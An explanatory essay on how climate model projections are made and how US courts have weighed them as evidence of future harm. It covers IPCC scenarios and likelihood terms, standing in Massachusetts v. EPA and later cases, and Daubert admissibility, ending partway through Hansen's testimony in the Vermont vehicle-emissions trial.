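# Climate model projections as courtroom evidence of future harm, and what their record implies for projections of AI catastrophe

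## How climate projections are made and where courts meet them

A climate projection describes how the climate would respond if greenhouse gas emissions followed a given path. Scientists make projections with computer models, and governments use them to plan sea walls, set building rules and decide how far to cut emissions. For about two decades, people have also taken projections to court, asking judges to act on floods, droughts and heat that have not yet happened. Some plaintiffs want a government to regulate emissions, while others want fossil-fuel companies to pay for damage, including future damage. In both kinds of case, a judge has to decide how much weight to give projections as evidence. Courts are only beginning to face the same question about advanced artificial intelligence, where some researchers put dates or probabilities on mass harm, and the climate cases offer experience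 they can draw on.

Much of the climate evidence traces back to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations bodies set up in 1988. Scientists from many countries volunteer to review the published literature for the IPCC, which does no research of its own, and they issue an assessment report about every six years. The physical-science volume of the sixth report came out in 2021.

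### From emissions to local damage

A projection that floods will damage a particular coastal town in 2080 starts from a scenario, which is an assumed future path of emissions and land use. The emissions determine how much greenhouse gas builds up in the air, the gas warms the planet, the warming changes the region's climate, and the changed climate damages the town. Each step adds uncertainty to the projection.

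Physics cannot determine which emissions scenario will occur, because that depends on what people decide to do. Wentz and Horton describe the five scenarios in the IPCC's sixth assessment in *Reference Guide on Climate Science*, a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for US judges. In the lowest scenario, emissions fall steeply and reach net zero around 2050. In the middle one, carbon dioxide emissions stay near present levels until mid-century and then decline. In the highest, which modellers have since retired, emissions climb for most of the century. According to Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* on the assessment, the best estimates of warming for 2100 range from potentially below 1.5°C to more than 4°C across the five scenarios. The IPCC does not assign a probability to any of them.

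Estimating carbon dioxide concentrations from emissions requires a model of the carbon cycle. Wentz and Horton report that about 44% of the carbon dioxide people have emitted over the past six decades has stayed in the air, while oceans and land have taken up the rest. Scientists expect that uptake to weaken as concentrations rise, but cannot say by exactly how much.

Feedback is the main difficulty in the next step, from greenhouse gas concentration to global warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker surfaces, which absorb more sunlight. Clouds are harder to model, and models differ in how much warming they project from the same amount of gas, which is known as model uncertainty.

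Regional climate also depends on natural variability, the fluctuations that the climate system produces without human influence. The best-known example is El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific. Natural variability can hide a warming trend for a few years globally and for decades in a single region, but it largely averages out over several decades across the whole globe.

The last link, projecting the damage, falls outside climate physics. The cost of a flood depends on what is in its path and whether the town has built a flood wall by then, so this work takes engineers, economists and sometimes doctors or ecologists. Their models have their own errors, and courts will often care most about this link.

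### A worked example

One short formula covers the link from concentration to global warming. It uses a quantity called climate sensitivity, which Somerville (2025), in *The Sixth Assessment Report of the IPCC*, defines as the warming expected at equilibrium from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. "At equilibrium" means after the climate has finished adjusting. The best estimate in the IPCC's *AR6 WGI Headline Statements* is 3°C. If S is the sensitivity, C₀ the starting concentration and C the later one, then approximately

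equilibrium warming = S × log₂(C / C₀)

The base-2 logarithm is the number of times the concentration has doubled. It is 1 after one doubling and 2 after two, so each doubling adds the same amount of warming.

Before industrialisation the air held about 280 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide. Suppose it now holds 420 ppm. The ratio is 1.5, which is 0.585 of a doubling. If S, the warming from a full doubling, is 3°C, the projected warming is 3°C × 0.585, or about 1.75°C. If S is 2.5°C, the result is about 1.5°C, and if S is 4°C, it is about 2.3°C. Uncertainty about S alone therefore changes the result by almost a degree.

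The choice of scenario can move the projected warming further. With S held at 3°C, the formula gives about 2.1°C if the concentration levels off at 450 ppm and about 5.1°C if it levels off at 900 ppm. Both concentrations are illustrative and do not correspond to particular IPCC scenarios.

These figures should all differ from the warming measured so far. In *Summary for Policymakers*, the short version of the 2021 volume, Allan, Arias and colleagues estimate human-caused warming between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019 at 1.07°C, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C. For the 2019 carbon dioxide concentration of 410 ppm, the formula gives about 1.65°C. Part of the gap arises because the oceans absorb heat slowly, so the surface keeps warming for centuries after the concentration stops rising. Burning fuel also releases aerosols, fine particles that mostly cool the surface. Allan and colleagues estimate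 that aerosols and other human influences apart from greenhouse gases have offset between 0 and 0.8°C of warming. Methane and nitrous oxide, which the formula leaves out, add warming, and with them included, greenhouse gases have so far caused between 1.0 and 2.0°C. Natural variability within the climate system probably accounts for no more than 0.2°C in either direction. An advocate who cited 1.75°C against 1.07°C as proof that models overstate warming would be comparing the eventual warming from carbon dioxide alone with the warming so far from all human influences.

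### Projection, forecast and attribution

A climate projection is an estimate of what would happen if certain assumptions held, whereas a weather forecast is a claim about what will happen. Wentz and Horton warn judges that a projection shows a possible future, which depends on what people do. If a team projects 4°C of warming on a high-emissions path and governments then cut emissions enough to avoid it, the team has not made a mistake. A fair test of its model would use the emissions that actually occurred and compare the warming it produces with the warming observed. Past projections of global temperature have mostly done well on that test.

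A climate projection is conditional on an emissions path, which creates a difficulty in court that a forecast would not. A plaintiff who relies on a high-emissions path has to defend both the model and the choice of path, and climate physics cannot justify that choice.

Attribution means estimating how far emissions, or one emitter's share of them, caused a change or loss that has already occurred. For extreme events, scientists often use the fraction of attributable risk, 1 − P₀/P₁, where P₁ is the probability of the event in the actual world and P₀ is its probability in a modelled world without human influence. If a heatwave has a 4% chance of occurring each year with emissions and would have a 1% chance without them, the fraction is 0.75.

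Attribution needs no assumption about future emissions, so it avoids one large source of uncertainty in projections. Courts still tend to see the two kinds of evidence together. A trend that scientists have already traced to emissions is a good reason to expect the trend to continue, and a plaintiff who has already lost some beach can more easily argue that the rest is at risk.

### Ensembles and hindcasts

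Modelling centres around the world run the same scenarios on their own models, and an international programme, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, gathers the results into an ensemble. The spread between the models is a rough measure of model uncertainty. To measure natural variability, a team can run one model many times with the same emissions but slightly different starting conditions. The climate system is chaotic, so the runs drift apart, and the differences between them come from chance alone.

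Wentz and Horton note that the average of many models is generally more reliable than any single model, but that it is often better to show each model's result, because an average hides the range. Even the full range reflects only the processes the models include. Engel and Overpeck (2013), in *Adaptation and the Courtroom*, give an example relevant to coastal suits. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. The range left out faster ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, which the models could not yet simulate, and the IPCC noted that this could add an unspecified amount. Within a few years, new papers had led to what Engel and Overpeck call a consensus that a rise of a metre or more was possible. The 59 centimetres was therefore never a worst case, and a court that relied on the 2007 report alone would soon have been using an outdated figure.

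Climate scientists test whether a model deserves trust with hindcasts, in which they run the model over past years and compare the output with what happened. There is only one Earth, as Engel and Overpeck observe, so scientists cannot compare it with a second one without emissions, the way a drug company compares treated patients with patients given a placebo. The thermometer record covers a century or more in many places. Ice cores, tree rings and sediments extend the comparison much further back, for instance to the end of the last ice age some 11,500 years ago.

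A good hindcast is evidence for a climate model, but modellers also use past observations to calibrate their models, and cross-examination can expose this limit. Matching observations used for calibration is an easier test than matching data the modellers never used. Ancient climates are valuable partly because they can supply such unused data. They also differ more from the present than the 1950s do, so they better test whether a model works in conditions outside recent experience.

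### The IPCC's likelihood scale

Hundreds of authors write an assessment report, and "probably" will not mean the same thing to all of them. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, drew up common guidance on uncertainty after a meeting in California. The sixth assessment gives these terms fixed meanings:

| Term | Probability |
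|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything very likely is also likely. They have also changed over time, which matters if an expert quotes an older report. In 2007 "likely" meant 66 to 90%, according to the IPCC's *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment*. Under the same guidance, authors may base a likelihood on calculation or on views they have sought from experts. A percentage in an assessment report may therefore be specialists' judgement rather than a calculated result.

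Besides likelihood, the IPCC uses a scale of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence depends on how much evidence supports a finding and how well the evidence and the experts agree. Wentz and Horton point out that low confidence means the evidence is too thin for scientists to agree on a claim, not that the claim is false.

### Why temperature is easier than rain or ice

Climate models project global average temperature better than any other variable. It depends mainly on the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it, and scientists understand that physics well. Averaging over the whole planet also cancels much of the natural variability.

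Rainfall depends on where winds carry moisture, and scientists understand air circulation less well than they understand heat. Global models also divide the surface into a grid of boxes, typically 100 to 300 kilometres across. A thunderstorm is smaller than one box, so modellers have to replace such processes with simplified statistical estimates. For some regions, models differ even on whether precipitation will increase or decrease. Wentz and Horton give the example of the western United States, where rainfall and snowfall increase in some models and decrease in others.

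Scientists use downscaling to project climate at the scale of a county or a river. Dynamical downscaling places a finer regional model, with grid boxes perhaps 1 to 50 kilometres wide, inside the global one. Statistical downscaling applies relationships researchers have found between past large-scale weather and local conditions. Both can add local detail, but neither removes errors from the global model. When Engel and Overpeck wrote, specialists disagreed about how far to trust the results.

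Local projections are not always uncertain, however. Storms and regional currents may dominate the sea level at one harbour over the next twenty years, but Engel and Overpeck argue that over fifty to a hundred years the uncertainty will be about the same as for the global rise. Uncertainty also depends as much on the variable as on the scale. An expert can say with some assurance that a given city will have worse heatwaves, even without a study of that city, because warming and heat are strongly linked and the pattern is widespread, but could say far less about the city's tornadoes.

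The collapse of an ice sheet is harder still to project. It depends partly on stresses at the edge of the ice, at a scale far smaller than a global model can resolve. It may also involve a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a large change becomes very hard to reverse. Scientists are much more certain that such thresholds exist than they are about the temperatures that would trigger them. One study that Wentz and Horton cite puts Greenland's threshold between 0.8 and 3.2°C above pre-industrial temperatures, and the world has already passed the bottom of that range. This is awkward for courts, because the outcomes with the largest consequences are often the ones experts can estimate least precisely.

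### Where a US court meets a projection

A projection can come before an American court at five points, and at each the judge asks something different of it.

- Standing: before a federal court will consider a claim, the plaintiff must show an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could relieve. A projection can help to show that a future injury is imminent and more than speculation.
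- Admissibility: the judge decides whether an expert may testify at all. Federal judges apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, together with factors from the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), such as whether anyone has tested the expert's method and whether it has a known error rate.
- Fact-finding at trial: once the testimony is in, a jury, or a judge sitting alone, weighs it against the other side's evidence.
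- Damages: a plaintiff who wants money must put a figure on the loss. If the loss lies partly in the future, as with a sea wall that the town has yet to build, the figure may rest on a projection.
- Record review: when someone challenges a decision by a government agency, the court generally holds no trial. The judge checks whether the agency's decision was reasonable on the material that it had before it.

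Few cases pass through all five. A suit can end at standing before anyone has examined the science, and review of an agency's record mostly replaces a trial. According to Wentz and Horton, most federal climate claims are against government bodies and typically arise under administrative law. Engel and Overpeck also found that judges had so far dealt with climate science mainly when reviewing agencies. They expected the science to be tested harder at trial, because a trial judge has no agency evaluation to rely on and there may be a jury.

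### Two standards of proof

In a civil trial, the party with the burden of proof has to show that its claim is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. This standard is called the preponderance of the evidence. Scientists usually demand more before they announce a finding. By convention they look for a p-value of 5% or less, meaning that if chance alone were at work, data at least this extreme would turn up at most one time in twenty. Wentz and Horton trace the convention to an aversion to false positives. As a result of the convention, researchers sometimes miss real effects. The civil standard, by contrast, treats mistakes in either party's favour as about equally bad.

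A court deciding whether a climate finding meets the civil standard of proof, more likely than not, has to look at the rest of the evidence as well as the p-value. A p-value of 5% does not mean that the effect has a 95% chance of being real, and a study that narrowly misses that threshold has not shown that the effect is more likely than not. The court therefore cannot assume that every publishable finding meets the civil standard, or that much of what falls short of publication does.

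The IPCC's likelihood terms translate more directly into legal standards of proof because they are probabilities. *Climate Science in Legal Contexts* (2026), a glossary for lawyers by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, correctly says that "very likely" goes well beyond what most civil claims require. Its suggestion that findings of low or medium confidence may also meet the civil standard is weaker. The IPCC now uses confidence levels to grade the evidence, without assigning probabilities. When it did attach numbers, in 2007, medium confidence meant about a 5 in 10 chance of being correct and low confidence about 2 in 10, and neither is more likely than not.

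A plaintiff must also prove the specific harm claimed, which is usually the last step in the chain of projections. Suppose that, under a given scenario, a region has a 70% chance of drying out and, if it does, a particular farm has a 70% chance of losing its orchards to drought. Each step counts as "likely" on the IPCC's scale, but the chance that both happen is 49%.

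## Predicted harm as grounds to sue

Article III of the US Constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies", which judges have read to mean that nobody may sue over a problem in general. A plaintiff needs standing. Under the test the Supreme Court set out in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the plaintiff must have an injury that is concrete, particular to them, and actual or imminent; the injury must be fairly traceable to the defendant; and a ruling must be likely to redress it (redressability).

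A projection of harm in 2100 fits poorly with the requirement that harm be "imminent". The plaintiff also has to show that some of the projected harm comes from this defendant and that a court order would reduce it, and the projection can fail to show either. Challenges to federal rules often go straight to an appeals court without a trial, so the plaintiff submits written declarations from witnesses, which the judges read alongside any government response.

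### Massachusetts v. EPA

Climate projections passed this test in the Supreme Court's *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007). The dispute began in October 1999, when 19 private organisations asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars and trucks under the federal Clean Air Act. EPA refused in 2003, concluding that the Act gave it no authority over greenhouse gases and that regulating them would be unwise anyway while scientists could not "unequivocally" establish the causal link with warming.

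Twelve states and several local governments and environmental groups challenged the refusal. The three appeals judges disagreed about standing. One did not definitively rule on it, one thought warming harmed humanity at large rather than these plaintiffs in particular, and one would have found that Massachusetts had standing. The Supreme Court agreed with the third judge, five to four. Because one petitioner with standing was enough, the justices looked closely only at Massachusetts.

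### What the declarations claimed

The petitioners filed 43 declarations on standing. The main scientific one came from Michael MacCracken, a physicist who had worked on climate models at a national laboratory and had run the office that coordinated federal climate research. In *Declaration of Michael C. MacCracken*, he drew mostly on the IPCC's 2001 assessment. He wrote that sea level had risen 10 to 20 centimetres over the 20th century and cited the IPCC's projection of a further 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. He considered 20 to 70 centimetres the more likely range. He said the projections depended on climate models and on scenarios of population, economic growth and energy technology in which governments made no new policy to cut emissions.

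Paul Kirshen said that climate change was already raising the sea along the coast around Boston. He expected that after the projected rise, a 10-year flood would be as large as the present 100-year flood. A flood that now has a 1% chance each year would then have a 10% chance. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one such flood would rise from about 26% to about 96%.

Karst Hoogeboom, a state official, described what Massachusetts stood to lose. The state owned a substantial part of the coast, including about 53 coastal parks, beaches and reserves. He believed that the sea would take a significant fraction of this property, either permanently or during storm surges, and that repairs could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Another witness, Christian Jacqz, used a computer map of the coast's elevation to estimate that the sea could take roughly 14 acres of land per mile of coastline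 by 2100, a strip about 35 metres wide.

EPA argued that its refusal to regulate made too little difference to matter, but it did not dispute the declarations, and it accepted that emissions cause warming. The majority relied on this, and more than once called the declarations uncontested or unchallenged.

The government could have contested the projections. It had done so in *Friends of the Earth v. Watson*, a California suit about federal financing of fossil-fuel projects abroad, for which MacCracken also wrote a declaration. *Declaration of Dr. David R. Legates* (Legates, 2005) supported the government's motion to end that case without a trial. The judge let the suit continue, but he had expert evidence from both sides to consider, while the justices in 2007 had it from only one.

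### Harm observed and harm predicted

Justice Stevens, who wrote for the majority, relied on existing damage as well as projections. He wrote that global sea levels had risen 10 to 20 centimetres "as a result of global warming" and that the water had begun to swallow the state's coastal land. He treated the predicted damage as the same injury growing worse over the next century. On this approach, Massachusetts already had an actual injury in 2007, and the projections only had to show that it would grow.

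Combining present and predicted harm makes imminence much easier to show, but only if the evidence of present harm is sound. On that evidence, Stevens went further than his witness, MacCracken, who wrote that warming had "contributed significantly" to the rise in sea level, which leaves room for other causes. MacCracken also cautioned that local sea level projections have to allow for land that is sinking or rising. The land around Boston is sinking, as Kirshen acknowledged in his declaration.

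States still put present harm first. *State and Local Government Climate Change Impacts* (2025), an appendix that a group of states and local governments sent to EPA, opens with the heat, wildfires and coastal flooding they say they already suffer.

### Special solicitude for a state

Stevens also relaxed the test for two reasons. The first was that Congress had given people a right to sue when EPA turns down a request for a rule. Under *Lujan*, someone with such a procedural right need not meet all the normal standards for immediacy and redressability. The court's order only has to create a possibility that the agency will reconsider. A private group could have made the same argument.

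His other reason applied only to states. A state that joins the Union gives up powers it could otherwise use to defend its territory, so Massachusetts cannot negotiate an emissions treaty with China or force Rhode Island to cut its emissions. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), the Court had let Georgia sue over pollution from copper companies in Tennessee. Stevens relied on that case to hold that Massachusetts was entitled to "special solicitude" when the Court considered its standing.

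In his dissent on standing, Chief Justice Roberts replied that the 1907 case concerned the remedies open to a state and had nothing to do with standing. He wrote that Congress had given states no special rights under this part of the Act, and that the petitioners' briefs had never cited the case. He added that Stevens still relied on an injury to Massachusetts as a landowner, which a private owner could also suffer. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a critique complaining that states could now get a hearing with "only the thinnest of allegations of harm".

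It is hard to tell how much the special solicitude mattered to the result. If it mattered a lot, a homeowner on the same beach with the same projections might have lost.

### The remote risk of catastrophe

EPA's main argument was that its refusal to regulate vehicle emissions had injured no one, because American vehicles contribute too little to warming. The majority put US transport at more than 6% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions and called this a meaningful contribution by any standard. Stevens wrote that agencies usually deal with large problems a step at a time, and that most challenges to regulation would fail if a step could escape review because it was small. He added that cutting American emissions would slow the growth of global emissions, whatever China and India did.

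He then wrote, "The risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real." "Remote" can mean unlikely or far off in time, and he did not say which he meant. The ruling depends less on this sentence than its wording suggests, because he had already found an injury in the loss of coastal land, which did not require a catastrophe.

Footnote 23, in which Stevens quoted two appeals-court decisions, could apply much more widely. In *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman* (1996), a case about logging limits that allegedly raised the risk of forest fires, the D.C. Circuit reasoned that the more drastic an injury is, the smaller the increase in its probability a plaintiff has to show. In *Village of Elk Grove Village v. Evans* (1993), the Seventh Circuit held that even a small probability of injury is enough if the remedy would reduce it.

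One way to make this rule precise is to multiply. Let Δp be the increase in probability that the defendant's conduct causes, and L the size of the loss. The plaintiff would have standing if

Δp × L > some minimum

A loss a thousand times worse would then need only a thousandth of the increase in probability. The footnote contains no such formula and no minimum. Taken literally, the formula would also let anyone who imagined a large enough loss sue at any probability above zero. The judges in *Glickman* avoided this by requiring a "non-trivial" increase, however grave the harm.

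The rule also concerns how much the defendant's conduct increases the risk, not the total risk. To apply it, a plaintiff has to project the harm with and without that conduct and take the difference. Climate plaintiffs often face a large total risk to which any one defendant adds very little.

### The dissent

Roberts, writing for four justices, took no position on how serious global warming was. He allowed that it might be a crisis and that governments might have done too little, but thought the remedy lay with Congress and the President. He also held that if the petitioners relied on the loss of coastal land as their injury, they had to prove every part of the test for that loss.

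Roberts found a single conclusory statement about existing harm in the 43 declarations. Kirshen had said, without elaborating, that climate change was raising the sea level around Boston, and had also named sinking land as a significant cause. Roberts saw no evidence that Massachusetts had lost land to warming. If he was right, the state had shown no present injury and had to succeed on the projections alone.

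Roberts used the petitioners' own figures to attack their predictions of land loss. The projected sea-level rise by 2100 was 20 to 70 centimetres. The computer map used to predict which land would flood had an average error of about 30 centimetres and a largest observed error of 70. Suppose the map shows a car park 50 centimetres above high water. With an average error, its true height might be 20 or 80 centimetres, so a 60-centimetre rise could flood it or leave it dry. Roberts thought it "difficult to put much stock in the predicted loss of land" when the map could be wrong by as much as the sea was expected to rise.

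Roberts would have rejected the claim even with a perfect map. He argued that a century-long horizon and a series of compounded estimates left the requirement of imminence "utterly toothless". *Whitmore v. Arkansas* (1990) had required a threatened injury to be "certainly impending". Roberts also quoted EPA's list of the steps in a climate projection, from future emissions to the effect on people. He wrote that the petitioners had never traced their lost land back through these steps to the emissions that EPA could have prevented.

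American vehicles produced about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide, but only about 4% of all greenhouse gases. The Act covered only new vehicles, so a rule might remove just a fraction of that 4%. About 80% of emissions came from outside the United States, and the petitioners could not predict what governments there would do. One declarant expected other countries to adopt the cleaner technology that American rules would produce, but Roberts called such statements fanciful. He complained that Massachusetts could "sue over any little bit" under the majority's reasoning.

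A rough calculation, which neither side made, shows how strong this objection is. If the sea were to rise 45 centimetres by 2100, the middle of the projected range, and removing 4% of emissions removed 4% of that rise, the sea would be 1.8 centimetres lower. The map's average error was 30 centimetres. An actual rule would have achieved less, because it could not have ended all vehicle emissions and greenhouse gas already in the air is still raising the sea.

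EPA later used climate models to make an argument of this kind. In a "futility analysis", it modelled US vehicle emissions from 2027 to 2100 and their effect on temperature and sea level. The Environmental Defense Fund has criticised the agency for documenting too little of the analysis.

### The majority's reply

Stevens answered the criticism of the land-loss evidence in footnote 21. He wrote that whether the coast will recede does not depend on whether anyone has worked out the exact boundaries of the land that will flood. The petitioners had said that the seas would keep rising and that Massachusetts would lose territory as a result. Stevens wrote that nobody disputed this, except perhaps the dissenters, and that the Court's earlier cases required nothing more.

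Stevens has the stronger argument on whether there would be an injury. Standing requires a concrete loss but no minimum area of land, and even the bottom of the IPCC's range was a rise of 9 centimetres. The errors in the map also matter less to a state than to a homeowner. If the map's elevations are too high in some places and too low in others, the errors partly cancel along a whole coastline, so the total loss may be fairly well known even when it is unclear whether a particular plot would be lost. The errors would not cancel if the elevations were too low everywhere.

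The map was only one source of uncertainty. Titus and Richman point out in *Maps of Lands Vulnerable to Sea Level Rise* that mapping land at risk also requires models of shoreline erosion and of how wetlands build up.

Stevens is less convincing on whether the remedy would work. A court can be sure that the coast will recede and still not know whether regulating new cars would save any of it. He wrote only that the risk would fall "to some extent". That was probably enough, because a state with a procedural right did not have to meet the usual standard. EPA responded to the ruling in 2009 with a formal finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare.

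### Counting cancers in NRDC v. EPA

Seven months before the Massachusetts ruling, the D.C. Circuit considered a projection that came with probabilities in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, challenged an EPA rule that let farmers and others keep using methyl bromide, a pesticide that destroys ozone high in the atmosphere. Losing that ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes more skin cancer. NRDC's expert projected that the new production allowed for 2005 would cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts.

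In March 2006 the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case for lack of standing. The judges had considered the annual risk to NRDC's members and found it trivial. NRDC asked for a rehearing. EPA's expert, who had built the model both sides used, then told the judges that an annual figure was not practical and that lifetime risk was more appropriate. In August the judges reversed themselves.

NRDC had nearly half a million members. If that is rounded to 500,000, the sums are as follows.

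| | Industry's estimate | EPA's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 129,000 |
| Expected cases among 500,000 members | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Chance of at least one case among them | 92% | 98% |

The judges stopped at the expected number of cases, inferring that two to four members would develop cancer because of the rule. The bottom row assumes that one member's cancer does not affect another's chance of developing it.

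The change of unit made the difference. A risk of 1 in 200,000 over a 75-year life is about 1 in 15 million a year, which does look trivial, and at that rate NRDC would expect one case among its members every thirty years. A plaintiff can make a risk look larger by lengthening the period or counting more people, and a defendant can make it look smaller by doing the opposite, so a court has to decide which unit suits the harm. Lifetime risk makes sense for a cancer that might appear decades after exposure.

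The judges repeated a warning from an earlier case that plaintiffs could present any hypothetical injury as an increased risk of future injury. They expressed no opinion on whether courts should take a quantitative approach. The judges then rejected NRDC's legal arguments.

Its projection did have an advantage over those in the Massachusetts case, because it estimated the harm from the challenged rule alone, while MacCracken's sea-level figures covered warming from all causes. The government did not dispute the model behind the plaintiff's projection in either case.

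### How later cases tightened the test

The D.C. Circuit soon adopted a much stricter test. In *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007), a case about tyre-pressure warnings, it required plaintiffs to show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm after that increase. Someone whose risk of a rare disease has doubled might meet the first requirement and fail the second. Under footnote 23, by contrast, a very grave harm can make up for a low probability.

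In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court also rejected the kind of inference that had helped NRDC. Based on the methyl bromide figures, it was almost certain that somebody in NRDC would fall ill, but nobody could identify that person in advance. After *Summers*, a large organisation had to identify a member who would suffer harm and could no longer rely on the statistical likelihood that some unnamed member would.

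In the surveillance case *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that widened government surveillance of foreigners abroad, because they expected agents to intercept their own conversations with foreign contacts. An appeals court had ruled that an "objectively reasonable likelihood" of interception was enough to sue. The Supreme Court rejected that standard by five votes to four, holding that a threatened injury had to be "certainly impending". Justice Alito, who wrote for the majority, had joined Roberts's 2007 dissent, which used the same phrase.

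Alito listed five things that all had to happen. The government had to target the plaintiffs' contacts, use this law rather than another power, get approval from a special court, succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications, and intercept a conversation that included one of the plaintiffs. He gave no probabilities, but if each step had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had occurred, the chance of all five would be 33%.

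Some of the plaintiffs had spent money to protect themselves, for example by travelling to meet people in person. Alito held that they could not create standing by paying to avoid a harm that was not certainly impending. By the same reasoning, a town that built a sea wall because of a projection could not rely on the cost of the wall for standing unless the threat of flooding was enough on its own.

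A strict reading of "certainly impending" would exclude most climate projections. In a footnote, Alito acknowledged that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, and in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014) the Court gave the two phrases as alternatives. Justice Breyer, dissenting in *Clapper*, argued that courts had often accepted injuries that were merely probable, citing the D.C. Circuit's methyl bromide decision. *Clapper* did not overrule the Massachusetts decision, and a coastal state could probably still show a substantial risk, since the sea keeps rising in all of the IPCC's scenarios. This would be much harder for a plaintiff who relied on a change in local rainfall, because models may disagree even about whether it will increase or decrease.

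Later in 2013 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, decided *Washington Environmental Council v. Bellon*. Two environmental groups wanted regulators in Washington State to limit greenhouse gases from five oil refineries. The judges ruled that the groups lacked standing, chiefly because the causal link to their members' injuries was too weak. The refineries produced about 6% of the state's emissions, whereas the vehicles and other transport in the Massachusetts case had produced about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide. An expert for the oil industry said the refineries' effect on the climate was too small to discern. The groups also could not claim the special solicitude that Massachusetts had received.

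Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming, so the refineries did contribute, but their share of global warming was very small, and a better projection of the total harm would not have made that share larger. A plaintiff can avoid this problem by suing over many sources at once, but then has to ask for a much broader order, and redressability becomes the obstacle, as it did for the young plaintiffs in *Juliana v. United States*.

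## Whether judges let projections in as expert testimony

EPA did not dispute the climate science in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, so the justices never had to decide whether the scientists' opinions were reliable enough to admit as evidence. At a trial, either side can ask the judge to exclude the other side's expert. Carmakers tried this in Vermont in 2007, within weeks of the Supreme Court's decision. Their main target was James Hansen, the director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, who predicted that ice sheets would disintegrate and raise the sea by metres. Judge Sessions (2007) admitted his testimony in *Green Mountain Chrysler Plymouth Dodge Jeep v. Crombie*, although he accepted that nobody could test this prediction in a laboratory, that it had no known error rate and that no existing model could produce it.

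### Rule 702 and the *Daubert* factors

Rule 702 lets a qualified expert give opinions in federal court if the testimony will help the judge or jury decide a fact, is based on sufficient facts or data, and reliably applies reliable principles and methods to the case. The party calling the expert must show that these conditions are more likely than not met.

From 1923 to 1993, the federal courts mainly wanted to know whether a scientific method had gained general acceptance in its field. *Daubert*, a suit over whether a drug caused birth defects, made the trial judge responsible for deciding whether the method was sound. The Supreme Court suggested four factors:

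- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and whether anyone has done so
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential rate of error, and whether there are standards for using it
- how widely the field accepts it

No single factor is decisive, and judges have added others, such as whether the expert did the research independently of the lawsuit. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), it held that judges must also screen testimony from engineers and other technical experts, and that they need to consider the four factors only where these help show whether testimony is reliable.

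A judge who admits an expert's opinion is not ruling that it is correct. Experts who use competing methods can both testify, and lawyers usually challenge weak but admissible evidence through cross-examination. Appeals courts overturn rulings on admissibility only for abuse of discretion, so two judges could treat the same expert differently and an appeals court could uphold both rulings.

An amendment that took effect in December 2023 added the burden of proof to the rule's text. The party calling the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets every condition. That burden already existed, but the committee that drafted the change thought too many judges had let juries decide whether an expert had enough data. Those judges had treated this as a question of how much weight the evidence deserved, when, in the committee's view, they should have decided it themselves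 before admitting the testimony.

State courts can set their own tests. When Engel and Overpeck wrote, they counted 33 states that followed *Daubert*, while others, including California and New York, still relied on general acceptance.

### What Hansen predicted

In 2005 Vermont adopted California's limits on greenhouse gases from new cars. Dealers, manufacturers and their trade associations sued, mainly arguing that federal fuel-economy law overrode the state's rules, and the trial took sixteen days in April and May 2007. Vermont's side called Hansen and Barrett Rock, a botanist, to explain the danger the rules were meant to address, so the projections came from the defense and the plaintiffs attacked them.

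The carmakers objected to Hansen's theory of a tipping point but did not question his credentials or his testimony about extinctions and regional climate. He described a tipping point as the point at which large changes need little or no further forcing. A forcing is anything that disturbs the balance between the energy the planet receives and the energy it loses, and greenhouse gases are the main one today.

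Hansen began with evidence from past climates. He expected two to three degrees of warming if emissions kept growing by about 2% a year. The Earth was last that warm about three and a half million years ago, when the sea was 25 metres higher. Ice can also melt quickly. During Meltwater Pulse 1A, near the end of the last ice age, the sea rose 20 metres in 400 years, or five metres a century.

He then explained how an ice sheet could break up rather than melt steadily. Surface meltwater drains to the base of the ice and lubricates it, so the ice slides faster and sheds more icebergs. He was most worried about West Antarctica, where the ice sits on bedrock below sea level, touches the ocean and could raise the sea by seven metres.

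He also saw signs that such a process had begun. The flow of icebergs from Greenland's largest ice stream had doubled in five years. The number of earthquakes in Greenland doubled between 1993 and 1999 and doubled again by 2005. The GRACE satellite, which detects changes in ice mass from the ice's gravity, showed that Greenland was losing more ice than snowfall replaced.

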